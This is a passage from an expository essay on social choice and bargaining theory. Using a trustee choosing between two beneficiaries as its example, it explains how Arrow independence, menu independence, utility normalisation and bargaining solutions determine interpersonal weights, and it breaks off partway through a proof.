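Economists call a more general result of this kind strong neutrality or welfarism. Hammond (1996), in *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem*, credits it to 1977 papers by d'Aspremont and Gevers and, separately, by Sen.

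The proof uses only two conditions from expected-utility theory: the trustee can compare any two options, and her ranking has no cycles. Dropping the other conditions for the group, as the min-of-means trustee did, is therefore not enough to avoid the problem. She avoided it only by bringing in her own view of which utility levels were equal.

### What each pair of options does to the weights

The same argument applies to x = (10, 0), y = (0, 10) and c = (6, 6). Ann and Ben disagree about every pair of these, so equal treatment produces a tie on each two-option menu. If a and b now stand for Ann's and Ben's weights, each tie fixes their ratio:

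| Menu | Equation for a tie | Ann's weight : Ben's weight |
|---|---|---|
| x and y | 10a = 10b | 1:1 |
| x and c | 10a = 6a + 6b | 3:2 |
| y and c | 10b = 6a + 6b | 2:3 |

By Harsanyi's theorem, one pair of weights must describe the trustee's ranking of all three options. Menu independence requires that pair to produce all three ties, but no pair of positive weights does. On the menu {x, c}, Ann would lose 4 units by moving from x to c, and Ben would gain 6. But 4 and 6 are meaningful only relative to something else, such as what each person would lose or gain from y. Without y, each person has a better option and a worse one, so Ann's and Ben's positions look alike.

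Replacing Arrow's rankings with utility functions doesn't help, for the same reason. Utilities show how strongly someone prefers one option to another only by comparison with a third option. When the menu has just two options, Arrow independence excludes every third option. On larger menus, menu independence still requires each pair to be ranked as it would be on its own two-option menu. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) illustrates this with two people and three acts. The people's preferences depend on a number α, but Arrow independence requires the group's ranking to be the same for every α strictly between 0 and 1.

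The economist Paul Samuelson conjectured that Arrow's theorem would still hold for expected-utility preferences. Schmeidler and Kalai (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, proved this for rules that are also continuous, which roughly means that small changes in people's utilities cannot make the group's utilities jump. They also showed that the conjecture is false without continuity. The proof above does not need continuity because it assumes anonymity, which is a stronger condition than Arrow's requirement that nobody be a dictator. Peitler and Schlag also cite Hylland's *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences* (1980), a comment on Schmeidler and Kalai's paper, among the works showing that restricting preferences to expected-utility ones is not enough to avoid the impossibility.

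### Children, toys and options nobody can choose

Peitler and Schlag keep rationality, strong Pareto and anonymity, and question the two independence conditions. Their case against Arrow independence builds on an example from Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*. Someone must choose between two options for five kindergarten children. Four children prefer the first option and one prefers the second, so the first looks better. A messenger then explains that the four children would each get 1,001 toys under the first option and 1,000 under the second. The fifth child has a fatal illness, and only the second option includes her treatment. Pearce would switch to the second option immediately, although no child's ranking has changed.

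Pearce offers another version to address the possible objection that he has learned more about the options, not about the children's preferences. In this version, the first four children shrug and ask to go back to playing, while the fifth expects the first option to cause a personal crisis she would probably never recover from. This tells him how much each child cares, and he again leans towards the second option.

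Pearce points out that when only two options are possible, Arrow independence has nothing outside the menu to exclude. He objects instead to relying on rankings alone. Peitler and Schlag use the example to argue against Arrow independence by adding four options that are possible but not currently feasible. In each of these, a different one of the first four children dies and all the others get 1,001 toys. We can now ask what risk of death a child would accept for one more toy. Suppose it is one in a thousand for each of the first four. If dying has a utility of 0 and living with 1,001 toys has a utility of 1, then living with 1,000 toys has a utility of 0.999. Of the two feasible options, the first has a total of 4 and the second has almost 5. If we set each child's scale using only those two options, the first would win by 4 to 1.

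The example is persuasive partly because readers know that death is terrible for any child, which is an interpersonal comparison. The added options produce the right answer because every child's worst outcome is equally dreadful. If the worst thing that could happen to the first four children were getting 1,000 toys, the same method would again favour the first option.

Pearce also gives a two-party example, which he credits to the economist Piotr Dworczak. Two women claim the same baby, and King Solomon asks them to consider a third option, cutting the baby in half. The first woman would rather lose the baby than see it cut, and the second would rather see it cut than lose it, so Solomon gives the baby to the first. If their views about cutting had been reversed, he would have given it to the second. Each woman wants the baby for herself in both cases, so Solomon's decision depends on what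 they think of an option he does not intend to carry out, which violates Arrow independence.

But adding up utilities on a 0-to-1 scale would give the baby to the wrong woman. For the first woman, keeping the baby is worth 1, cutting it is worth 0, and losing it is worth, say, 0.7. For the second woman, having the baby is worth 1 and losing it is worth 0. The total is therefore 1 if the first woman gets the baby and 1.7 if the second does. Solomon uses the women's answers as evidence of who the mother is, while adding utilities uses them to measure how much each woman has to lose. So even if infeasible options contain useful information, it does not follow that scaling is the right way to use it.

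Arrow defended his condition with the case of a candidate who dies after an election. He thought we should cross the name off every voter's list and look only at how voters ranked the survivors. Pearce replies that a dead candidate is "irrelevant as a candidate, but not informationally irrelevant", because how voters ranked that candidate may still be evidence of how they feel about the others.

Pearce goes further, arguing that a rational and sympathetic observer must violate Arrow independence. His observer does not know what each option would be like for each person. Learning everyone's rankings rules out some possibilities, and she ranks the options by expected utility over those that remain. She respects unanimous preferences and treats everyone alike. Arrow's theorem then implies that her ranking of two options must sometimes depend on how people rank other options. This is a good argument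 against calling Arrow independence a requirement of rationality. But it assumes that, for each profile, the observer has a single ranking of all the options, whatever the menu. Someone who wants to keep Arrow independence can give up that assumption instead.

### The last apple

The usual example against menu independence comes from Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). A dinner guest politely declines the last apple in the basket, but would have taken one if there had been two. Adding a second apple reverses her choice between taking the first one and taking nothing, which is reasonable. Sen concludes that we cannot tell whether someone's choices are consistent without knowing their aims, values or norms. Peitler and Schlag think that fairness between people can depend on the menu in the same way.

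In *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, Bossert and Suzumura (2008) explain the guest's behaviour while keeping her preferences fixed. She always prefers an apple to nothing, but she follows a norm against taking the last one. They represent a norm as a list of pairs, each made up of a menu and an option that the norm forbids choosing from that menu. The guest picks her favourite among the options that the norm allows. Her ranking satisfies menu independence even though her choices seem to violate it.

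They also discuss another of Sen's cases, in which the chooser learns something from the menu. Someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would stay at home if the acquaintance also offered cocaine, because the offer changes what the guest expects tea at that house to be like. One set of preferences can explain both choices if we distinguish tea in a house with drugs from tea in a house presumably without them.

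Both explanations could apply to the trustee. She might have a rule against giving everything to one beneficiary when an even split is possible, or she might learn something about the trust's finances from the options a lawyer presents. Neither requires her to change how much Ben's gain counts against Ann's loss, so the apple example is weak evidence for weights that depend on the menu. Bossert and Suzumura's method also has a weakness, because they put almost no limits on what a norm can be. A norm that forbids everything except the option someone actually chose would make any behaviour fit any ranking, so we need to know a trustee's norms in advance to test whether her weights are fixed.

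### Letting the menu or the setting choose the units

Peitler and Schlag weaken the two independence conditions one at a time, without dropping either completely, using the idea of a comparable option. An option is comparable relative to a set of other options if each person can find some lottery over that set that they like exactly as much. The lottery can differ from person to person. In effect, each person must rank the option somewhere between their worst and best options in the set.

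For instance, c is comparable relative to {x, y}. Ann likes c exactly as much as a 60% chance of x and a 40% chance of y, and Ben likes it exactly as much as a 40% chance of x and a 60% chance of y. But y is not comparable relative to {x, c}, because y gives Ann 0, while x and c each give her at least 6.

Their first theorem keeps Arrow independence and weakens menu independence. The ranking now has to stay the same only when the options we remove are comparable relative to those that remain. If there are n people and at least 2n + 4 possible options, which means eight for Ann and Ben, exactly one rule satisfies this condition along with the other four. It rescales each person's utility so that their worst option on the menu gets 0 and their best gets 1, and adds the results. Anyone who is indifferent between all the options on the menu gets 0 throughout. On the original scale, each person's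 weight is

1 ÷ (utility of their best option on the menu − utility of their worst option on the menu).

When x, y and c are all available, each person's utilities range from 0 to 10, so the weights are equal and c ranks first. Without y, Ann's range shrinks to 4 and Ben's to 6. The weights become 1/4 and 1/6, a ratio of 3:2, and x ties with c. The weaker condition allows this change because y was not comparable relative to the options that remained.

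The equal weights follow from how we must rank a menu with just two options, one best for Ann and worst for Ben, and the other the reverse. Equal treatment requires a tie. The tie remains if we add options that lie between these two for both people, because each person's best and worst options stay the same. By Harsanyi's theorem, the ranking is given by a weighted sum of utilities. The two extreme options are worth (1, 0) and (0, 1) on the new scales, so they can tie only if the weights are equal. If the original menu lacks such extremes, we can introduce them as infeasible options, make them feasible, and then remove them without affecting the ranking of the original options.

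Dropping menu independence avoids the impossibility only if Arrow independence applies to the menu as a whole. Peitler and Schlag report that Sen, in 1993, also considered a stricter version, in which the ranking of any two options depends only on people's preferences between those two. He found that the impossibility then holds even without menu independence. Under this stricter version, the trustee could not use Ann's and Ben's opinions of y to compare x with c, even when y was on the menu.

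The second theorem keeps menu independence and weakens Arrow independence. Preferences about infeasible options may now affect the ranking, unless those options are comparable relative to the rest of the setting and remain so when the preferences change. Again, with at least 2n + 4 possible options, only one rule satisfies all the conditions. That rule, relative utilitarianism over the setting, gives 0 to each person's worst possible option and 1 to their best, whether or not either is feasible. The weights are therefore the same for every menu, as long as the setting and the profile don't change.

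The joint ranking of two options can change when someone's preferences change. In an example from *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017), one person gives three options utilities of 1, 0 and 0, and another gives them 1/3, 1 and 0. The first option has a higher total than the second, 4/3 to 1. If the first person's utility for the second option rises to 1/2, the second option wins by 3/2 to 4/3, although both people still rank the two options as before. We can detect the change in the first person's preferences only by using the third option, which does not need to be feasible.

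Both theorems depend on which options count as irrelevant. In 1999, the economists Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens had used a weaker condition that applies only to redundant options. An option is redundant if a single lottery over the others is exactly as good for everyone. An option worth 5 to each person would be redundant relative to {x, y}, because a coin toss between x and y gives both people 5. The compromise c is comparable but not redundant, since no lottery over x and y gives both people 6.

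Peitler and Schlag show that if their conditions covered only redundant options, other rules would satisfy them too. One such rule adds 1 to each person's 0-to-1 utility and finds the lottery that maximises the product of these sums. Each person's sum at that lottery becomes their weight. If the compromise gave Ann 9 and Ben 6, with x and y as before and any other possible options redundant, the weights would be 1.9 and 1.6 instead of 1 and 1. Dhillon and Mertens still derived relative utilitarianism in this setting, but they needed further assumptions. With fewer than 2n + 1 possible options, even Peitler and Schlag's stronger conditions allow other rules.

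Scaling also has a drawback unrelated to independence. Chichilnisky (1983), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities and Cardinal Preferences*, proves that when the number of options is finite, no continuous rule can both treat people anonymously and adopt any preferences that everyone shares. Adding up 0-to-1 utilities is anonymous and adopts shared preferences, so it must sometimes be discontinuous. If Ann and Ben have exactly opposite preferences, every option has the same total and the trustee is indifferent. The slightest change in Ben's utilities can then give the trustee a strict preference.

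### Favouring one party, or bringing in a comparison

A trustee could also stop treating Ann and Ben equally. If we drop anonymity from either of Peitler and Schlag's theorems, any positive weights on the 0-to-1 utilities satisfy the remaining conditions. A founder could then tell the trustee to give Ann's utility twice the weight of Ben's. But this would not fix the trade-off between x and c, because the utility units would still depend on the menu or the setting.

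To keep both independence conditions in full, the trustee must treat Ann and Ben even more unequally. She could adopt Ann's ranking as her own, but that gives Ben a weight of zero and so violates strong Pareto. She could instead let Ben decide whenever Ann is indifferent, but that violates the expected-utility conditions. She would then rank (10, 0) below (10, 3) and above (0, 3), so some lottery between (10, 3) and (0, 3) should be exactly as good as (10, 0). But a lottery with any chance of (0, 3) is worse for Ann than (10, 0), so it ranks lower. With no chance of (0, 3), the lottery is just (10, 3), which ranks higher.

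The remaining possibility is to give the rule information beyond preferences, such as an impartial observer's judgement that Ben's 10 units count for twice as much as Ann's. The table compares the possible solutions in the original utility units. The second row is based on the assumption that each person's utilities range from 0 to 10 over the whole setting.

| Way out | What the trustee gives up | Weights on {x, y, c} | Weights on {x, c} |
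|---|---|---|---|
| Scale over the menu | Menu independence | 1:1 | 3:2 |
| Scale over the setting | Arrow independence | 1:1 | 1:1 |
| Follow Ann | Anonymity and strong Pareto | 1:0 | 1:0 |
| Use an observer's comparison | Relying on preferences alone | 1:2 | 1:2 |

Arrow imposed his independence condition partly to keep interpersonal comparisons out of the group's ranking. Pearce recalls that the economist Clifford Hildreth replied in 1953 that any rule without a dictator already makes such comparisons, because it has to settle whose preference prevails when people disagree. Chichilnisky notes that giving everyone the same minimum and maximum utility can be seen as a weak form of interpersonal comparison. A trustee who scales Ann's and Ben's utilities from 0 to 1 treats the gap between Ann's worst and best options as equal in importance to the gap between Ben's, though their preferences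 give her no reason to do so.

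## Setting the units by normalisation

Scaling everyone's utility to run from 0 to 1 gives each person a weight of one over their range, which is the gap in utility between their best and worst options. If we change Ben's unit, his weight changes to match, so the arbitrary units cancel out.

For x = (10, 0), y = (0, 10) and c = (6, 6), both people's utilities have a range of 10, and the compromise c wins with a rescaled total of 1.2, against 1 each for x and y. Economists call this kind of procedure normalisation. It requires deciding how to measure the spread of a person's utilities and which options to measure it over.

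### Range or variance

The range depends only on a person's best and worst options. We could instead divide by the standard deviation, which takes every option into account. It is the square root of the variance, the average squared distance between a person's utilities and their mean. On the menu of x, y and c, Ann and Ben each have utilities of 0, 6 and 10 in some order, so their standard deviations are also equal, at about 4.1, and c still wins.

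The two measures can disagree when the menu contains many similar options. Suppose an adviser adds ten almost identical proposals, each worth 0 to Ann and 5 to Ben. Both ranges are still 10, so scaling by the range still selects c. But most of Ben's utilities are now close to 5, so his standard deviation falls to about 2, while Ann's falls only to about 3. Ben's weight becomes slightly more than 1.5 times Ann's, and y narrowly wins. If the trustee counted the ten proposals as one, c would win again. To use the standard deviation, she therefore needs a rule for when two proposals count as the same option. The range avoids that problem, but a single extreme option can change it greatly.

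With only two options, normalising by range or by standard deviation gives the same ratio of weights, because each person's standard deviation is half their range.

### An option nobody wants

Now add an option d = (−10, 0). It might be an investment that would wipe out Ann's income and leave nothing for Ben. Both of them prefer c to d, so d has no chance of winning. But Ann's utilities now run from −10 to 10, which doubles her range to 20, while Ben's range is still 10. The weights change from 1:1 to 1:2, and y wins:

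| Option | Ann | Ben | Rescaled total without d | Rescaled total with d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| y | 0 | 10 | 1 | **1.5** |
| c | 6 | 6 | **1.2** | 1.4 |
| d | −10 | 0 | – | 0 |

Using the standard deviation doesn't help here. Adding d makes Ben's weight about 1.8 times Ann's, and y wins again.

Whoever draws up the menu can exploit this. Ben's lawyer can get him his favourite option by adding any option that is worth less than −5 to Ann and leaves Ben's range unchanged. She doesn't have to lie about anyone's preferences or persuade anyone that d is a good idea. Ann's lawyer can respond by adding (0, −10), which makes the weights equal again and restores the compromise. Ben's lawyer can then add something even worse for Ann, and nothing in the rule stops the two of them from continuing indefinitely.

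Gonczarowski and Segev (2026), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, note that Arrow criticised 0-to-1 scaling on these grounds in 1951, calling it "extremely unsatisfactory". An arbitrator can partly answer this objection by limiting the menu to options that everyone likes at least as much as having no agreement, as Peitler and Schlag do in bargaining. If Ann would get 0 without an agreement, this excludes d. But a trustee can often act without the beneficiaries' consent, so she can't exclude an option just because Ann would refuse it.

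### Leaving out dominated options

An option is dominated if some other option, or a lottery over other options, is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) argues that adding or removing dominated options should not affect the choice. In its main example, the parties are moral theories. Abdullah runs a grant programme and is unsure whether all sentient creatures matter morally or only humans do. He receives applications for cash transfers to poor communities, leaflets promoting veganism, the eradication of a local disease that mostly affects humans but also harms some animals, and migraine research that would inject rats with an enormous number of randomly selected chemicals.

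Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the value of each application according to the two theories. If Abdullah thinks the theories are equally likely to be true, scaling by the range gives these totals:

| Application | All sentient creatures matter | Only humans matter | Total without the rat research | Total with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 | 1 | **1.86** |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
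| Disease eradication | 15 | 9 | **1.4** | 1.83 |
| Rat research | −50 | 0 | – | 0 |

Without the rat research, both theories have a range of 10 and disease eradication wins. The rat research increases the range of the theory that counts all creatures to 70, so that theory's preference for disease eradication over cash transfers shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.07. The other theory still prefers cash transfers by 0.1, so cash transfers now beat disease eradication. Adding an option that is terrible for rats has therefore reduced the influence of the theory that counts them. Surely Abdullah should choose among the other three options as if the fourth application had never arrived.

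Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the spread only over the Pareto frontier. The first three applications are on the frontier, but the rat research is not, because cash transfers are better according to both theories. Both ranges are therefore 10 whether or not anyone submits the rat research, and disease eradication wins. The same method works for Ann and Ben. With d available, the frontier still runs from y through c to x, so both ranges are 10 and c wins.

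But Ben's lawyer can get round the repair by replacing d with e = (−10, 10.1), which is slightly better for Ben than y and much worse for Ann than anything else. Because e is Ben's favourite, it is on the frontier. Ann's range is 20 again and Ben's is 10.1. The rescaled totals are about 1.49 for y, 1.39 for c, and 1 each for x and e. The trustee chooses y, and was never going to choose e. Similarly, if the rat research had a value of 10.1 on the theory that only humans matter, cash transfers would win even with scaling over the frontier.

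The repair makes manipulation harder, because Ben's lawyer has to find something that at least one person has a reason to want, and in a real trust she might not be able to. But the weights still depend on the menu.

### Measuring how much an option wastes

Gonczarowski and Segev also use the Pareto frontier, but to measure how far an option falls short of the best one available, in a way that allows comparisons between groups and menus. They scale each person's utility so that the worst point on the frontier for that person is 0 and the best is 1, then take the average across people. An option's inefficiency is the highest average available minus its own average. For x, y, c and d, the averages are 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and −0.5, so the inefficiencies are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 1.1. Removing d leaves the other three unchanged.

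They prove that six conditions single out this measure, apart from a common unit:

- Making someone better off and nobody worse off reduces inefficiency.
- Exchanging people's preferences makes no difference.
- A lottery's inefficiency is the average of its prizes' inefficiencies, weighted by their probabilities.
- Copying the whole problem for a second group, with no interaction between the two, does not change the differences between options.
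- Every menu has an option or lottery with an inefficiency of 0.
- Removing options does not change the differences between those that remain, as long as each person's best option and worst undominated option are as good for them as before.

The last condition explains why Gonczarowski and Segev reach a different answer from ordinary 0-to-1 scaling. They note that if we replace "worst undominated option" with "worst option" in this condition, a similar argument leads to scaling over all the options. So whether d should affect the weights depends on whether someone's low point can be an outcome that nobody has a reason to choose. The condition doesn't limit the effect of e, because e lowers Ann's worst undominated outcome. Adding e raises the inefficiency of c from 0 to about 0.05 and reduces that of y from 0.1 to 0.

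The measure is useful where no common currency exists. Gonczarowski and Segev apply it to a popular method of allocating things like housing and school places, in which people take turns choosing in a random order. They show that this method's inefficiency is never more than about 0.69, and that no method based only on people's rankings of the objects can reduce the worst case by more than about 28%.

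### Scaling over the whole setting

We can keep the weights the same for every menu by measuring each person's range of utility over the setting. This is the version of relative utilitarianism in Peitler and Schlag's second theorem, and several economists have derived the same rule from other premises.

Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, accept that a rule based on strength of preference must violate Arrow's independence condition. They weaken Arrow's conditions to allow for this, and show that scaling each person's utility from 0 to 1 and adding up the results is the only rule that satisfies the weaker conditions.

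Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, extends Dhillon and Mertens's result to people who disagree about probabilities as well as outcomes. In his model, people choose between acts, which specify what happens in each possible state of the world. His rule averages people's probabilities and adds up their 0-to-1 utilities. One of his main conditions, independence of redundant acts, adapts Dhillon and Mertens's condition on redundant options. Changing people's preferences about redundant acts must not affect how the group ranks the other acts, as long as the redundant acts remain redundant. Without anonymity, his conditions still give each person's 0-to-1 utility a positive weight that is the same for nearly every profile, but the weights can differ between people.

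Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, reach the rule from a single profile, as Harsanyi did. They measure strength of preference as a difference between two probabilities. If Ann's best option is x, her worst is y, and she finds c exactly as good as a 60% chance of x and a 40% chance of y, then her preference for x over c has a strength of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Their impartiality condition says that if only two people disagree about a pair of lotteries, and their preferences are equally strong, the group must be indifferent. Ann prefers x to y with a strength of 1, and Ben prefers y to x with the same strength, so x and y must tie. By Harsanyi's theorem, that tie makes the weights on the 0-to-1 utilities equal. Mongin and d'Aspremont had thought equal weights required a condition connecting different profiles, but Karni and Weymark reply that this claim was too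 strong.

Karni and Weymark describe two other approaches. Karni's 1998 version allows each person to face a different lottery, and compares levels of utility instead of strengths of preference. It assumes that people have equal utility when each has the same chance of getting their best outcome and otherwise gets their worst. Tilman Börgers and Yan-Min Choo start from the decision-maker's choices. If the trustee is indifferent between x and c, she is willing to give up 0.4 of Ann's range to gain 0.6 of Ben's, so her weights for Ann and Ben on the 0-to-1 scales are 3:2. Börgers and Choo then add conditions relating her rankings for different profiles, and these conditions make the ratio 1:1.

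In 2000, the economist Uzi Segal derived the rule for dividing a stock of goods. As Gonczarowski and Segev explain, he allowed for the possibility that nobody receives any of it, which provides a natural low point. If Ann and Ben each care only about their own share, the worst outcome for each is getting nothing and the best is getting everything. Under the rule, giving everything to Ann and giving everything to Ben are equally good, which is why Segal's paper is titled *Let's Agree That All Dictatorships Are Equally Bad*.

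Each derivation has a premise that treats the full distance from worst to best as equally important for everyone, so the number of derivations adds less support than it seems to. Karni and Weymark call this a normative judgement and accept that the arguments for their measure of strength are contentious. Their rule treats people as equally capable of wellbeing even if they are not, and Karni and Weymark follow Robbins in basing that on ethics instead of science. Someone who believes that Ben has much more at stake than Ann will reject the impartiality condition for x and y, and the theorem gives them no reason to accept it.

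### Who decides what is possible

Scaling over the setting stops Ben's lawyer from changing the weights by adding options to a menu, but the lawyer can still try to change the setting. If d is in the setting, the weights are 1:2 for every menu, including menus without d, and the trustee chooses y from x, y and c. If d is not in the setting, the weights are 1:1 and the trustee chooses c. If the trustee draws up the setting before any decision arises, it is hard for anyone to tailor it to a particular case. But a mistake in the setting affects every later decision.

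In a passage that Brandl quotes, Dhillon and Mertens recommend including everyone's best and worst alternatives from a universal set "limited only by feasibility and justice". A person's scale then depends on their own preferences and on "the philosophy of the state adopted". In a trust, the founder's terms could replace that philosophy. If d involves evicting Ann from the family home, which the terms forbid, the trustee could leave d out of the normalisation as unjust. But this would also settle how much Ann's gains count against Ben's in decisions unrelated to the house.

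Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that, even with a set of all possible options, the choice should not depend on whether the set contains a dominated option. We could again measure the range over the Pareto frontier, now that of the whole setting, so that d would not affect the weights. An option like e would still change them, and a broad setting is more likely to contain such an option.

A very broad setting creates another problem. Suppose it includes Ann's and Ben's deaths, as the setting in the kindergarten example included the children's. Ann would accept a risk of death of up to 1% to get x instead of y, and Ben would accept up to 10% to get y instead of x. If death has a utility of 0 and each person's favourite option a utility of 1, then y is worth 0.99 to Ann and x is worth 0.9 to Ben. The gap between x and y is 0.01 for Ann and 0.1 for Ben, which amounts to weights of 1:10 on their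 original scales, so y wins. Ann's lower limit could mean that she doesn't care much whether she gets x or y, or that she is more afraid of dying than Ben is. Her preferences between lotteries are the same either way, so normalisation gives her the same weight in both cases, though only the first seems a good reason to give her less say over the trust.

Brandl thinks that constant weights are reasonable, and perhaps desirable, as long as the set of outcomes is fixed, but that they lose their appeal when we compare situations with different sets of outcomes. If we shrink the set of outcomes and measure the ranges again, the ranking of the remaining options can change, as it does on a menu. Karni and Weymark also acknowledge that adding an alternative can reverse the group's ranking of two others, and say this is arguably an unsatisfactory feature of the rule.

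### When there is no best or worst

Range scaling also requires everyone's utilities to have limits. Suppose Ann's utility is the number of thousands of dollars she receives, and Ben's is the square root of the number he receives. Neither has a best outcome, because more money is always better. If we apply the same cap of $100,000 to both people, Ann's range is 100 and Ben's is 10, so the weights are 1:10. If we raise the cap to $10 million, their ranges are 10,000 and 100, and the weights become 1:100. Each time we raise the cap, Ann's weight falls relative to Ben's. Without a cap, both ranges are infinite and the rule gives no weights.

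Brandl deals with this by assuming that utilities are bounded. Peitler and Schlag consider only profiles in which each person has a best and a worst option in the setting. A menu may lack a best option even if the setting has one. For example, Ben might be able to receive any share of the fund short of the whole, so a larger share is always available. Peitler and Schlag then measure his range up to the limit his utility approaches. If the setting has no natural limits, they suggest scaling over the menu instead. That at least gives a definite answer, but it brings back the problem with d.

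### Prices for students and adults

Peitler and Schlag apply setting-based scaling to a case where the limits are fairly natural. A company sells a product that costs nothing to make, and a regulator must decide whether it can charge students and adults different prices. If it can, it charges students $20 and adults $35. If it can't, it charges everyone $30. The two groups' consumer surplus, which is the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they actually pay, is as follows:

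| | Different prices | One price |
|---|---|---|
| Students' surplus | $10,000 | $2,500 |
| Adults' surplus | $61,250 | $80,000 |
| Total surplus | $71,250 | **$82,500** |
| Students' surplus, scaled | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Adults' surplus, scaled | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Scaled total | **0.50** | 0.39 |

Peitler and Schlag scale the figures over all prices from the cost of production upwards. The best outcome for buyers is a free product, which would be worth $40,000 to students and $245,000 to adults. The worst is a price so high that they buy nothing. Each group's scaled figure is its surplus divided by its maximum. The total surplus is higher with one price, but if the groups are the same size, the scaled total is higher with different prices.

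With one price, adults gain $18,750 and students lose $7,500. Adults could therefore pay students an amount between these two figures and leave both groups better off than with different prices. If such a payment were part of the policy, both methods would favour one price, because both respect unanimous preferences. Peitler and Schlag point out that governments typically don't arrange these payments, and see the lower weight on adults' surplus as making up for that.

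Group size also matters, because the scaled total adds up the utilities of all buyers. If students make up less than about 29% of buyers, charging one price has the higher scaled total. If the regulator instead scaled over the menu of two policies, the policy preferred by the larger group would always have the higher total, as in the kindergarten example.

With groups of equal size, a dollar of students' surplus counts for about six times as much as a dollar of adults' surplus, because adults would gain about six times as much from getting the product free. That might be fair if adults were simply richer. But if the product were a medicine that adults needed more than students did, their greater need would produce the same demand figures and reduce their weight in the same way. The regulator can't tell which explanation is correct from the prices people are willing to pay.

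### Using money as the unit

Adding up surplus in dollars is also a kind of normalisation. It sets each person's unit of utility so that an extra dollar adds 1 for everyone. The weights then do not depend on the menu or the setting. Peitler and Schlag object that the weights depend on using dollars instead of some other good.

We can adapt the numbers from their proof to Ann and Ben. Suppose a bottle of wine is worth $3 to Ann and 50 cents to Ben, and the trustee can give either one bottle to Ann or $2 to Ben. If the trustee measures in dollars, Ann's bottle is worth 3 and Ben's money is worth 2, so Ann should get the wine. If the trustee measures in bottles, Ann's bottle is worth 1 and Ben's $2 is worth 4, so Ben should get the money. Their preferences are the same in both calculations, so the trustee needs a further reason to measure in dollars rather than bottles.

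Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber proposed a narrower comparison in 2021. In their model, as Gonczarowski and Segev describe it, each option specifies how much each person consumes, and people care only about their own consumption. Fleurbaey and Zuber scale everyone's utility so that a small increase in consumption adds the same amount of utility for each person at the poverty line. Above or below the line, the increase can add more utility for one person than for another.

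The method still works when utilities have no upper limit. In the earlier example, Ann's utility is the number of thousands of dollars she receives, and Ben's is the square root of the number he receives. Suppose they consume whatever they receive and the poverty line is $25,000. A small increase at that point adds ten times as much to Ann's original utility as to Ben's, so the weights are 1:10. Raising the cap on what they can receive, or adding an option like d or e, doesn't change this ratio.

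The poverty line does affect the weights. With a line of $16,000, they would be 1:8. The trustee also has to make an interpersonal comparison, because she has to accept that a small increase in consumption matters equally to Ann and Ben when both are at the line. And she needs a measure of consumption that covers everything in the trust, including Ann's right to stay in the family home.

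## Bargaining solutions and the weights they imply

Bargaining theory uses another kind of reference point, called the disagreement point, which is the pair of utilities the parties would get without an agreement. Suppose the trust can do nothing until Ann and Ben agree. The disagreement point is then the utility each would have if the trust did nothing. A bargaining solution is a rule that selects an outcome from the feasible pairs of utilities, given the disagreement point. An arbitrator can use such a rule to decide for the parties, and economists use bargaining solutions to predict outcomes such as the wage a firm and a union will agree on.

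Let u₁ and u₂ be Ann's and Ben's utilities, and let d₁ and d₂ be their utilities at the disagreement point. Ann's gain from an agreement is u₁ − d₁, and Ben's is u₂ − d₂. Three solutions matter most here:

- The Nash solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, maximises the product of the gains, (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂).
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975, gives each person the same fraction of their largest possible gain, and makes that fraction as large as it can be. A person's largest possible gain is the most they could get from any outcome that leaves the other no worse off than at the disagreement point.
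- The relative utilitarian solution divides each person's gain by their largest possible gain and maximises the sum. This is how Peitler and Schlag apply their menu-based scaling to bargaining.

### How the three solutions differ

Let the disagreement point be (0, 0) and allow lotteries. From x = (10, 0), y = (0, 10) and c = (6, 6), all three solutions select c. Now add an option z = (9, 4). The compromise c lies exactly on the line from y to z, so it's still on the Pareto frontier, but the solutions no longer agree:

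| Options | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Relative utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, c | (6, 6) | (6, 6) | (6, 6) |
| x, y, c, z | (7.5, 5) | (6, 6) | (9, 4) |
| x, c, z | (7.5, 5) | (7.9, 4.7) | (6, 6) |

With all four options, the product of the gains is 36 at both c and z and reaches 37.5 at a lottery between them that is worth 7.5 to Ann and 5 to Ben. Each person could gain at most 10, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them equal amounts. The relative utilitarian solution selects z because its rescaled total is 1.3, compared with 1.2 for c.

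All three solutions select efficient outcomes, ignore the units of utility, and treat the parties alike when their positions are symmetric. Nash's remaining condition was contraction consistency, meaning that removing options other than the chosen one doesn't change the choice. The bargaining literature calls this "independence of irrelevant alternatives", a name Arrow gave to a different condition. The Nash outcome is still feasible after we remove y, so it remains the Nash outcome. The other two solutions violate the condition. Removing y cuts Ben's largest possible gain from 10 to 6. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution then gives him less, because it gives both parties the same fraction of their largest possible gains, and his is now smaller. The relative utilitarian solution gives him more, because dividing by 6 instead of 10 makes each of his units count for more.

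Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced contraction consistency with a monotonicity condition. If new options let Ben have at least as much as before at every level of Ann's utility, and Ann's largest possible gain does not change, then Ben must not end up worse off. Adding z to the original menu is such a change, yet Ben's utility falls from 6 to 5 under the Nash solution and to 4 under the relative utilitarian one.

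All three solutions satisfy a weaker form of contraction consistency, which applies only when removing options leaves everyone's largest possible gain unchanged. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, shows that the relative utilitarian solution is the only solution that combines this weaker condition with efficiency, symmetry, indifference to units and two conditions about lotteries. The first requires that an option chosen when lotteries are unavailable still be among the best when they become available. The second requires that if two outcomes are both best and lotteries are available, every lottery between them is also best.

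His proof for two parties is short, and we can follow it with x, y, c and z:

1. Start from a different, symmetric menu whose only efficient options are (10, 3) and (3, 10). Efficiency and symmetry require the rule to choose both.
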